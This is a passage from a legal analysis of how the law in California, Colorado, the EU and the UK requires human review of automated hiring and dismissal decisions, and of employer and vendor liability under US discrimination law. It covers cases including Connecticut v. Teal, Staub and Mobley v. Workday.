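Wilson Turner Kosmo's *September 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) explains that an earlier bill, SB 7, would have required the reviewer to examine the system's output and also "compile and review other relevant information", such as peer reviews and managers' evaluations. Reviewing only the timecards would not have met this requirement.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. According to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), he shared the concerns behind the bill but thought it imposed "overly broad restrictions" on employers and that the state's forthcoming privacy regulations already "partially covered" the subject. His veto message, which the National Law Review quotes, also objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that applied to even "the most innocuous tools". State senator Choi had asked for the veto on similar grounds, arguing in *Veto Request*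 (2025) that the bill regulated low-risk uses and decisions in which people already took part.

The objection to the notices is more persuasive. SB 7 would have required employers to give notice before using most tools, and it covered nearly every kind of employment decision, including job assignments. An employee who gets a notice about the software that assigns her tasks, another about her evaluations and a third about promotions may stop reading them before she gets the one about her dismissal. The employer would also have to prepare all of these notices, whether or not the tools had caused any harm.

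Newsom's point about overlap between SB 7 and California's privacy regulations is weaker. SB 7's review duty would have applied when a person took part in a decision but relied mainly on the software, and the final regulations leave out those decisions. "Partially covered" was accurate, but the regulations left out many of the decisions that worried SB 7's supporters.

McNerney returned with a narrower bill, SB 947. The National Law Review lists the main cuts: the bill applies to discipline and dismissal instead of virtually all employment decisions, protects employees but not independent contractors, and requires notice only after the decision. The legislature then narrowed it further. In June 2026, according to the privacy committee's analysis, the bill still required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and entitled workers to a copy of 12 months of their data, along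 with the system's output and the vendor's name. The signed version instead requires corroboration and a description of the data.

Legislators narrowed the bill's scope and required fewer notices in direct response to the veto. Newsom's reported objections do not explain why the signed act also requires less of the reviewer. Once the bill no longer covered hiring, the stricter duty would have added little work, since an employer that disciplines 20 people a year based on software flags could open their personnel files in an afternoon. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed SB 947, and some of the later cuts may have been concessions to them.

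### Overseeing the system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems while they are in use. These include most systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, monitor staff, or help decide on promotion and dismissal. The duties for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Two articles divide the work between the company that supplies the system and the employer that uses it. Article 14 applies to the supplier, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to

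- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case, and
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell workers and their representatives about a high-risk system before using it at work, and tell people, including applicants, when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Article 86 lets anyone significantly affected by a decision ask what role the system played. An employer that breaks Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover,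 whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

Neither AI Act article requires a person to examine each candidate. If the manager with 600 red files had full training and a working override button, she would have everything Article 14 is meant to give her, and could still reject someone after five seconds. A regulator could object that this is not effective oversight, especially if the supplier's instructions recommend sampling the rejected files and the employer never does so. But an employer that reads a random 60 of the 600 and changes the scoring when it finds mistakes might comply, even though nobody individually reviewed the other 540. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to those 540 rejections, so complying with the AI Act does not make them lawful.

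The AI Act addresses problems that individual review can miss. A reviewer who opens one woman's file usually cannot notice that women receive green scores much less often than men, but someone who monitors the results as a whole can.

### Asking for a person after a decision

Article 22(3) of the GDPR grants a right to human intervention when a decision relies on the contract or consent exception. It does not specify what the person who intervenes must do.

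Under the 2018 guidelines from the EU data protection authorities, the reviewer should have the same authority as someone reviewing a case before a decision, examine it as thoroughly, and consider anything the person adds. If a candidate with a red score asks for a review, the employer can't simply run the tool again or confirm that her score was 41. Someone has to read her application and consider her explanation, for example that the tool counted two years of parental leave as unemployment.

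The employer normally has one month to respond to a request for review and can take two more if the request is complicated. Article 22(3) does not require it to keep the vacancy open in the meantime. A candidate's challenge may succeed only after someone else has started the job, so a review on request is less useful in hiring than in a dispute over a continuing contract.

Article 22C of the UK GDPR sets out the safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. One is a duty to tell people about the decision, which matters because an applicant who receives an ordinary rejection email has no reason to ask for a human reviewer.

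The UK wording also has a gap. Article 22A uses "meaningful human involvement" to decide whether the rules apply, but Article 22C requires only "human intervention". On a literal reading, a token review might satisfy Article 22C even though it would fail the test in Article 22A. That would make little sense, because contesting a decision is useless if the reviewer will not reconsider it. The government can make regulations to set out the safeguards in more detail.

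Under both laws, an applicant first has to show that the decision was solely automated, or get the employer to admit it. If a manager read her file and rejected her because of the score, these articles give her no right to have the decision reviewed.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers, most of whom worked in the UK, had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers mainly wanted information about how the companies' systems had treated them. Part of that claim depended on whether the decisions were automated, so the court had to consider what Uber's human reviewers had done.

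In the case about deactivated accounts, Uber notified drivers that they had broken their contracts by committing fraud and that it had shut off their accounts, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023). They could no longer work through the app and lost a large part of their income. Nobody at Uber had spoken to them personally. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber also treated the decisions as final, with no possibility of reactivation. The drivers therefore had no real opportunity to give their side before or after the decision.

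Uber argued that people had made the decisions. It said that its standard practice was for specially trained staff to review accounts after its systems flagged potentially fraudulent behaviour. The lower court accepted Uber's account of human involvement. According to Fountain Court Chambers, where one of the barristers who assisted the drivers works, the appeal court overturned that finding and described the reviews as not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

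The lack of contact with drivers was important to this conclusion. Uber could temporarily block an account and warn the driver, and that would have been a good time to talk to them. But WageIndicator notes that the court had seen no examples or figures of cases in which the Risk team contacted a blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent.

Fraud signals are easy to misread without the driver's explanation. A driver who repeatedly takes a longer route might be inflating fares or avoiding roadworks that the map does not show. Like the reviewer who counted 14 missed shifts, staff who look only at the trip data see the same pattern that triggered the flag, and more training in reading that data would not tell them about the roadworks.

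The Ola case was less about reviewers. The drivers wanted to know how Ola calculated their fraud probability scores and earnings profiles and how it allocated journeys. According to WageIndicator, the legal questions were whether these decisions significantly affected the drivers and whether Ola could rely on an exception. The appeal court treated the fraud scores and ride allocation as automated decisions. In 2021 the lower court had already found that Ola's system deducted money from drivers' earnings without human intervention. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, as far as he knew, no court had previously found that workers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

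The court ordered Uber to give the deactivated drivers the personal data behind the deactivations so that they could check whether it was accurate and had been used lawfully. Eurofound (2023), the EU agency for research on working conditions, adds that the companies could not rely on trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied, and Faragher (2023), in *Uber fined after 'robo-firing' drivers*, put the penalty at €584,000. Uber was penalised for withholding information and received no separate penalty for the inadequate review.

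The cases show fairly clearly what employers should avoid, but less clearly what would have been enough. Calling each driver would have helped Uber's case, but a reviewer who calls and then always follows the system still contributes little to the decision.

### Colorado's definition of a meaningful review

Colorado has the most detailed definition. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives people a right to "meaningful human review" after an unfavourable decision. The employer designates a reviewer, who must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. This person must also

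- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available,
- have training in how to conduct the review,
- not "default to the system output", and
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the types of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The reviewer does not need access to source code or trade secrets. The company that built the system must give the employer any relevant instructions for the review.

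The requirement to consider "primary evidence" would probably settle the timecard case. The employee's leave record is relevant and available, so a reviewer who ignored it would not have conducted a meaningful review. For a job applicant, the primary evidence would include her CV and her answers, and the reviewer could not substitute the suitability score for them. But the act does not require a new reviewer, so the employer could designate the manager who made the original decision.

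Colorado's right also covers decisions in which a person took part. The system need only have "materially influenced" the decision, meaning that its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. Suppose a manager read the file of a candidate the system had rated amber, then rejected her partly because of that rating. In the EU or the UK, this is probably a human decision, and she has no right to a second one. In Colorado she could ask for a review, unless the employer shows that the rating made no difference.

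Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the employer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and explain the person's rights. The person can ask for more information, including the name of the system and its developer. She can also correct factual errors in her data, such as a record of two years' experience when she has eight, but she has no right to correct the score itself. To dispute a low score for "adaptability", she has to ask for a review.

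The largest uncertainty is that the same provision requires an employer to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A firm could hardly call it unreasonable to reopen one dismissed employee's file, but a firm with 750 rejected applicants might say that it can't review them all. It would first have to show that many of them had asked for a review. The attorney general issued proposed rules on 11 August 2026, and the statute requires final rules on both the disclosures and the review by 1 January 2027. The final rules could narrow the exception considerably or leave it to be argued case by case.

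The act replaced a broader one from 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that lawmakers replaced the duties to manage these systems' risks and assess their impact with notices, explanations and individual rights. Holland & Knight (2026) considers the "materially influence" standard more precise than the old law's test. The change makes the law easier to comply with, but it leaves applicants more responsible for finding mistakes. In the earlier example, an impact assessment might have shown that the tool selected women at 64% of the men's rate, but none of the 45 women with green scores or the 355 without them could tell this from her own result.

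Only the attorney general can enforce the act. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be corrected, the employer usually gets 60 days to correct it before enforcement begins, but it may lose this opportunity if its violations are knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that also covers lending, housing, insurance and health care, so employers may reasonably expect few inspections.

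### Both kinds of review for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive would have given the Uber drivers most of what they lacked. It covers people who work through digital labour platforms, including the self-employed. It takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026, so a driver's rights depend on what her country has enacted.

Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It must also provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the decision with the worker. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and reasoned reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible,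 offer adequate compensation.

These rights apply to decisions a system "supported" as well as those it made, so a platform can't avoid them by adding a person who approves the system's recommendations. The directive does not list what the person who terminates an account must read, so the Amsterdam court's reasoning remains useful: a person who never hears from the driver might sign the decision without adding anything to it.

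The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems. Those staff must be able to override automated decisions, and they are protected from dismissal and other adverse treatment for doing so. A junior employee expected to disagree with an expensive system may need that protection more than more training. Colorado's act has no equivalent. SB 947 protects employees who assert their rights or help enforce it, but that may not include a reviewer who only tells her manager that the software is wrong.

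## Why an employer remains responsible for a decision it hands over

Laws on human review add to much older duties under discrimination law, which covers an employment decision whether a manager, a machine or an outside company made it. An employer that hands over the work keeps those duties. In the United States, the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate statutes cover age and disability.

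Title VII allows two kinds of claim. In a disparate-treatment claim, an applicant has to show that the employer treated her worse because of a protected trait, such as her race. In a disparate-impact claim, she can win without proving intent if a neutral-looking practice has an adverse impact on her group and the employer cannot justify it. Disparate impact matters most for software, since a scoring tool has no intentions and the employer that bought it may never have thought about race.

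### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The theory comes from a case about aptitude tests. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Duke Power Company restricted its Black employees to the labor department before Title VII. From 1965 it required anyone who wanted to transfer out to have a high school diploma or pass two professionally prepared tests. Nobody showed that these requirements had a racial purpose. The company still lost in 1971, because the requirements kept out a disproportionate number of Black people and it had not shown that they were related to job performance.

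Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps:

- *Adverse impact.* The applicant shows that a particular practice, such as a test or a cut-off score, caused it.
- *Job-relatedness and business necessity.* The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job in question and consistent with business necessity.
- *A less discriminatory alternative.* If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less adverse impact, and that the employer refused to adopt it.

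In the example of 1,000 applications, the women's ratio of 0.64 fails the four-fifths rule, but courts often also ask whether chance could explain the gap. With 600 men and 400 women, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, so a rejected woman would have good evidence of adverse impact.

The employer would then have to justify the tool. Even if it did, she might show that the tool predicts performance just as well when it ignores career breaks, and that more women then score green. An employer that rents the tool may have to ask the vendor for that change, which it could make quickly if it had built the tool itself. But the vendor not offering that setting is a weak reason for refusing.

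### When the employer cannot see inside the tool

An employer that knows only the colour rating each candidate received will find it hard to prove that the score is job-related. It has to show what the score measures and why that matters in the job. The vendor knows which features of a CV affect the score, but may refuse to disclose them, claiming they are trade secrets. An employer may have given "adaptability" a heavy weight without knowing how the tool detects it in a CV.

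The employer could test the tool from outside by comparing scores with the later performance of the people it hired, but the tool would have rated nearly all of them green. The employer might learn whether people who scored 95 work better than people who scored 85, but it has never seen anyone who scored 41 do the job. The rejected women are challenging the cutoff for green, and the employer has almost no performance data for people below it.

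An employer may be able to rely on a vendor's own validation study. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978, let employers use a test publisher's study under certain conditions. The study must clearly show that the procedure is valid, and the people studied must do substantially the same work as the employer's own staff. It must also examine whether the test is fair to the race, sex and ethnic groups that are significant in the employer's labour market.

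A study of how a hiring tool performs on call-centre workers would not support using it to choose accountants. Under the guidelines, the employer remains responsible for complying and cannot substitute a publisher's reputation, sales literature or customer testimonials for evidence. The guidelines do not bind courts, and their drafters were thinking of written tests. If a vendor retrains its model every few months, a study of last year's version may not describe the one that rejected an applicant.

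An opaque tool is a problem for applicants too, because they normally have to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, which is difficult when dozens of inputs feed a single score. But Title VII lets a court treat the whole decision process as one practice if the applicant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis, so an employer can't count on the tool's complexity to defeat the claim.

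### A fair final result after an unfair filter

An employer might hope to avoid these questions by choosing carefully among the people the software lets through. Connecticut made a version of this argument in *Teal*.

The state had provisionally promoted four Black employees to supervisor, and they had done the job for almost two years. To keep it, they first had to pass a written test, which they failed. The state then chose among those who had passed, considering past work performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It also took steps that the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, though the state disputed that description.

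| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Won promotion | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |

Black candidates passed the test at 68% of the white rate but were promoted at about 1.7 times the white rate. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

The Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Title VII protects "any individual" from practices that limit job opportunities, and the four employees who failed the test gained nothing when the state promoted other Black candidates. Justice Powell argued in dissent that plaintiffs prove disparate impact with statistics about groups, so the group's final result should count as well. His point about consistency has some force, but the state looked at work performance only for people who had passed, so it never considered the two years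 these four had spent doing the job.

The Court did not hold that the test was unlawful. Connecticut could still defend it by proving that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

If the manager in the earlier example hires ten men and ten women from the green group, the women's hiring rate is 2.5% (10 of 400) and the men's is 1.7% (10 of 600), so the employer's final figures favour women. The 355 women who were not green could still challenge the filter if only green candidates could go forward. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, applies *Teal* to AI recommendations in the same way and argues that a balanced overall result does not excuse a discriminatory component.

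*Teal* applies less clearly when a score only influences the manager's decision, because Connecticut's test was a pass-fail barrier. *The Bottom Line Limitation to the Rule of Griggs v. Duke Power*, a law review article on the decision, argues that courts should also reject the bottom-line defence where most observers assumed it would apply.

### Discriminatory terms from an outside company

Arizona had outsourced more than Connecticut. According to the opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the state let its employees defer part of their wages until retirement. It invited companies to bid, selected several, and required employees who joined the plan to invest through one of them. All the companies used separate mortality tables for men and women. Because women live longer on average, a woman received a smaller monthly annuity than a man of the same age who had saved as much. Nathalie Norris, who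 was deferring $199.50 a month, sued the state.

In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), five justices held that Arizona had violated Title VII even though insurers calculated and paid the benefits. They said that an employer that adopts a discriminatory benefit plan is liable "regardless of whether third parties are also involved in the discrimination". If no insurer would offer equal terms, the Court said, the employer had to provide the benefit itself or not at all. The Social Security Administration noted in its summary that the judgment did not stop insurers from selling annuities with unequal terms.

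The closest equivalent to *Norris* in hiring would be an employer finding that every screening tool on the market discriminates unlawfully. By the reasoning in that case, the employer would have to screen the applications itself.

The comparison is limited because the insurers' tables distinguished openly between men and women, so Norris did not need to prove disparate impact, and because the case was about benefits. The Court stressed that Arizona had chosen the companies, signed contracts with them and given employees no other way to use the plan. An employer that sends every applicant through one vendor's tool is in much the same position. An employer that advertises on a public job board and also recruits elsewhere has a better argument that the board's ranking of candidates is not the employer's own practice.

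### Biased input and an unbiased signature

An employer may also argue that the person who made the final decision was unbiased. The Supreme Court considered this defence in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), which did not involve software.

Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and a military reservist, and his two supervisors resented his military obligations. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later told the head of human resources, Linda Buck, that he had ignored it. Buck had nothing against reservists. She read his personnel file and fired him. Staub complained that his supervisor had invented the reason for the warning, but Buck only consulted a colleague and stood by her decision, according to Employer Law Report's *Supreme Court upholds cats paw liability* (2011). A jury awarded him $57,640, but an appeals court overturned the verdict.

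The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for Staub. It held that an employer can be liable if a supervisor acts out of bias, intends to harm the employee's position, and is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the final decision (SCOTUSblog, *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*). The Court also declined to protect employers merely because they investigate independently first, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2011). The investigation helps only if it finds grounds for dismissal that don't depend on the biased report.

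Two justices preferred a narrower rule. According to the Federalist Society's summary of his concurrence, Justice Alito would have held employers liable when the decision-maker "merely rubberstamps" a biased recommendation, or knows about possible bias and doesn't investigate independently. An employer whose reviewers approve biased recommendations without looking at them would be liable under either rule.

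Buck opened Staub's personnel file. That step would have cleared the employee whose timecards showed 14 missed shifts, but Staub's file contained the disputed warning, so reading it did not help Buck establish the truth. A recruiter who checks a suitability score against the vendor's summary of the candidate may have the same problem, because both could contain the same mistake.

*Staub* applies to software only by analogy, because it requires a biased supervisor who intends the result, and a tool that has learned a pattern from old hiring data has no intent. The case is more directly useful if a person introduced the bias, for example a supervisor who deliberately has the tool mark down reservists. It also arose under a statute that protects members of the military, though SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap* notes that other discrimination laws have closely similar wording. An applicant who can't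 identify a biased person would do better to rely on *Teal*, which doesn't require one.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

These precedents still stand, but the federal government largely no longer wants to enforce the theory behind *Teal*. On 27 January 2025, the EEOC removed 2023 guidance on how disparate impact applies to hiring software. The guidance had also told employers that they could be responsible for a tool a vendor designed or ran. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it US policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts". As Chang explains, the order also directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, expressly including those under Title VII.

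An executive order can direct agencies but cannot amend a statute. Disparate impact remains in the text of Title VII, so an applicant can still sue. She normally has to file a charge with the EEOC first, but if the agency does not pursue it, she can request a right-to-sue notice and go to court herself. Chang makes a similar point about the guidance, which only explained duties the statute imposed.

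Without the EEOC, applicants lose an investigator that can demand an employer's records for every applicant before anyone files a lawsuit, at no charge to the person who complained. An applicant then has to find a lawyer, draft a plausible complaint, and usually survive a motion to dismiss before she can demand those records.

Creel and Rynarzewska, in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, suggest that the retreat may only postpone liability, since a later administration could reverse the policy. That warning is fair for an employer that keeps using the same tool. But a reversal may come too late for people the tool has already rejected, because they generally have only 180 or 300 days to file a charge.

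The order also does not affect claims of intentional discrimination, which some software cases involve. In 2022, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the agency, the software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. One applicant discovered the rule when the company rejected her under her real date of birth, then offered her an interview after she reapplied with a more recent one. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000.

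An age limit written into the software is an unusually easy case because the company had set the rule and changing a single date exposed it. If a tool had instead learned to mark down CVs that list older qualifications, the EEOC would probably have needed the disparate-impact theory, which it is now under orders to avoid.

### California's civil rights regulations

States can enforce their own discrimination laws whatever the federal agencies do. California has added regulations on automated decision systems to its main employment discrimination law. They took effect on 1 October 2025 and apply to employers with five or more employees in the state. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, an employer may be liable if its use of a system has a disparate impact, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

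The regulations cover any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit. Unlike California's privacy regulations, they apply even if a qualified person analyses each case.

An employer can use anti-bias testing in its defence, and an applicant can use a lack of testing as evidence against the employer, so employers have a reason to ask vendors for test results before signing a contract. An employer that tests the tool, finds a ratio of 0.64 and keeps using it also takes a risk. It must keep selection criteria, outputs and audit findings for four years, and the applicant's lawyer may find evidence of adverse impact in those records.

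The regulations also define an employer's "agent" to include anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated system. A vendor may therefore be liable alongside its client, which remains the employer.

### Lawsuits that end before anyone examines the software

The Standard's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is the hard part* (2026) reports that a widely predicted wave of lawsuits by applicants against employers over outsourced decisions has yet to arrive.

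*Harper v. Sirius XM Radio* is one of the few cases that directly test the employer's responsibility. Arshon Harper says the company rejected all of his roughly 150 job applications. Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026) describes his claim that a screening tool called iCIMS scored applicants on details such as their schools and zip codes, which can stand in for race. He sued Sirius XM, not the vendor. By contrast, the law firm KMK Law notes that the employers' liability was not before the court in *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading case against a vendor.

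According to the docket on PacerMonitor, Sirius XM has asked for judgment on the pleadings, which would end the case without a trial. The case was still at an early stage in August 2026, and the court had made no findings about the tool.

In July 2026, Judge William Orrick refused to stop Meta from completing the dismissals of 26 employees who had sued the company, alleging that it used AI to choose whom to lay off. He observed that "they were not in the rooms where it happened", but said he might still grant a longer-lasting order if they produced evidence of whether and how Meta had used AI improperly. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, adds that he saw "serious questions" in the case. The ruling decided only whether to block the layoffs for the time being, so it didn't clear Meta's systems.

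Like most US workers, these workers had also signed arbitration agreements, so they can't bring a class action or put their main claims before a jury. Because arbitration is confidential, even if one worker proves that a system discriminates, others may never hear about it.

Other employers have won outright. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions in hiring discrimination cases that included allegations of AI screening. It concludes that an employer can defeat such a claim without a court deciding whether it used AI. For example, an applicant who lacked a licence the job required would probably lose however the employer had screened applications.

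Victories like these weaken the idea that handing a decision to software reliably brings scrutiny. They don't establish that delegation protects an employer, because the court never decides that question.

### The employer as controller in Europe

European data protection law requires more explanation from the employer. The GDPR, like UK law, distinguishes a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. An employer that pays a vendor to screen applicants for its own vacancies is normally the controller.

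The employer, as controller, must be able to demonstrate that it follows the rules. It may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it needs a contract that limits the vendor to the employer's documented instructions. An applicant can therefore put questions to the employer even when only the vendor knows the answers. If the vendor will not supply them, the employer may be unable to meet its duties.

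She can also claim compensation from the employer if it is responsible for an unlawful use of her data that caused her damage. When the vendor shares the responsibility, she can recover the full amount from either of them, and whichever one pays can then claim the other's share.

If a vendor acting as the employer's processor decides to train a model for other clients on the same CVs, it normally becomes a controller for that use and has its own duties to the applicants. The employer remains the controller for its own hiring.

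## When the vendor becomes liable as well

An employer stays responsible for a decision it outsources, but a rejected applicant may also be able to sue the vendor that scored her. In the EU, the SCHUFA judgment gives her a basis for a claim against the vendor by treating its score as a decision. In the United States, the main test case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which applicants sued the software company but none of the employers that rejected them. As of December 2026, the court has decided which claims may go forward and what evidence Workday must hand over, but not whether its tools discriminate.

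### More than 100 rejections

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (Lin, 2024), a ruling by federal judge Rita Lin, sets out Derek Mobley's allegations and takes them as true, as courts do at that stage. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His CV lists a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and his graduation year, 1995. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and all of them rejected him. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that mirrored the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

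Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. He would have had a weak case against any one of the employers, since a single rejection is poor evidence that a company disadvantages a whole group. His rejections formed a pattern only because the same vendor had handled every application. Lin contrasted his case with an earlier one in which a driver's own dismissal was the only evidence of a disparity. She compared Mobley's record to that of 100 qualified applicants like him, all rejected by the same employer.

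The pattern of rejections was enough to start a lawsuit but would not be enough to win it. If each application had a 2% chance of leading to an offer, about 13% of people who sent 100 applications would receive no offers, even without discrimination. To prove adverse impact, Mobley needs data on the tools' results for other applicants.

Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not allege enough to bring Workday under the discrimination statutes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* She let him amend it. The second complaint argued that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of its customers, or an "indirect employer" that interfered with applicants' access to jobs. In July 2024 she rejected the employment agency argument, accepted the agent argument, and did not need to decide whether Workday was an indirect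 employer.

### The failed employment-agency theory

Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability discrimination apply to employment agencies as well as employers. An employment agency regularly "procures" employees for an employer, which Lin took to mean finding them. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday only after deciding to apply. Because screening people who have already applied is not the same as finding them, Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and did not allow Mobley to amend it.

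The answer might have been different for another product. In 2024 Workday bought HiredScore, whose Fetch feature suggests people for open jobs (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). That is closer to what a recruitment agency does, but Mobley's 2024 complaint was about screening.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

The same statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that an outside company can be liable as an agent when an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to that company. According to the complaint, Workday's customers had handed over their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage".

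One of her precedents, *Spirt*, resembles the Arizona pension case. A federal appeals court held a benefits administrator liable because it calculated pensions from mortality tables that gave men higher payments. The employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to the administrator, and the method of calculation did not matter. Lin reasoned that a vendor's liability likewise should not depend on whether it uses software or staff to reject applicants. Otherwise, the administrator in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculation.

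Workday replied that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. It cited *Miller v. Maxwell's*, in which the federal appeals court for California and other western states had refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Lin thought the reasons for that decision did not apply to Workday. The appeals court had wanted to protect individuals with limited resources, and it expected employers to control their own supervisors. Workday is a large company, and Mobley did not allege that its customers tightly controlled its tools.

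At the hearing, the judge asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to customers who don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that the customers could be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. If the vendor could not be an agent, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

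Without the agency theory, applicants could still bring a disparate-impact claim against the employers, which requires no proof of intent. But they would lose any claim against the vendor, the only company that knew about the discrimination. They would also lose compensatory and punitive damages, which Title VII allows only for intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because nothing in the complaint suggested that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, and knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it. She allowed his disparate-impact claims for race, age and disability to proceed.

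### Applying criteria by rote or taking part in the decision

Most software companies are not their customers' agents, so Lin had to explain why Workday might be. She distinguished software that implements an employer's criteria "in a rote way" from software that participates in the decision. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out every applicant over 40 by birth date, the employer has broken the law, but neither the spreadsheet company nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has helped choose whom to reject.

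In ordinary screening, a "kill question" about the right to work in the UK is clearly a rote criterion, while a suitability score that the vendor's model works out from a CV clearly is not. The difficult cases are in between, as when a recruiter gives "adaptability" a weight of 30% and the model determines what in a CV counts as evidence of it. The employer chose the weight, but recognising adaptability requires most of the judgment, so the vendor probably takes part in the decision. If the tool only counted years of experience and multiplied them by the employer's weight, the vendor's role would be much closer to the spreadsheet company's.

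Workday argues that its customers make the decisions. It told the court that they can "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its AI features, and that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin compared this with Workday's description of its Candidate Skills Match feature, which extracts skills from a job posting and an application, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin did not see how that differed from assessing applicants. She added that even if Workday's tools never reject anyone automatically, taking part in a decision covers more than automatic rejection.

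Her point counters the claim that Workday does not assess applicants. It is weaker against the claim that customers make their own decisions, a factual dispute in which neither side has yet proved its case. The rejection from Unum at 1:50 a.m. suggests that nobody read Mobley's file, but it does not show whose criteria the software applied. If Unum had written a screening question that automatically rejected applicants, Mobley would have received the same email at the same hour.

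### Whether an employer controls a model it cannot inspect

Lin asked which function the employer had handed over. Chang reaches the same result from the general law of agency, using the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American common law that courts often follow. It has four requirements:

- The employer must show that it agrees to the vendor acting for it. It does this by signing a contract and uploading its job postings.
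- The vendor must act on the employer's behalf, and screening serves the employer's need to hire.
- The vendor must be subject to the employer's control.
- The vendor must agree to act, or simply perform the service.

Chang starts here because Title VII does not define "agent". The Supreme Court held in 1992 that an undefined term with a settled common-law meaning normally keeps that meaning in a federal statute. On this view, the agency theory does not depend on the EEOC, which backed Mobley in April 2024 and withdrew its guidance on hiring software nine months later. But a court that adopts the common-law meaning must adopt all of it, including its requirement of control.

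The argument that a vendor acts as the employer's agent is weakest on control. An employer usually cannot see a vendor's decision rules, let alone direct them while the tool is running. A vendor that works by its own methods, which the client may not inspect or change, looks more like an independent supplier than an agent.

Chang replies that the legal test is whether the employer has a right to control the agent, even if it never uses that right. Under the Restatement, someone can be an agent even if the client may not dictate their professional judgment. For instance, a client who hires a lawyer to settle a dispute can say what outcome she wants and withdraw the instruction, even if she can't follow the lawyer's reasoning. According to Chang, Workday's customers can end the contract, switch features off or reconfigure them, audit the results and overrule individual ratings.

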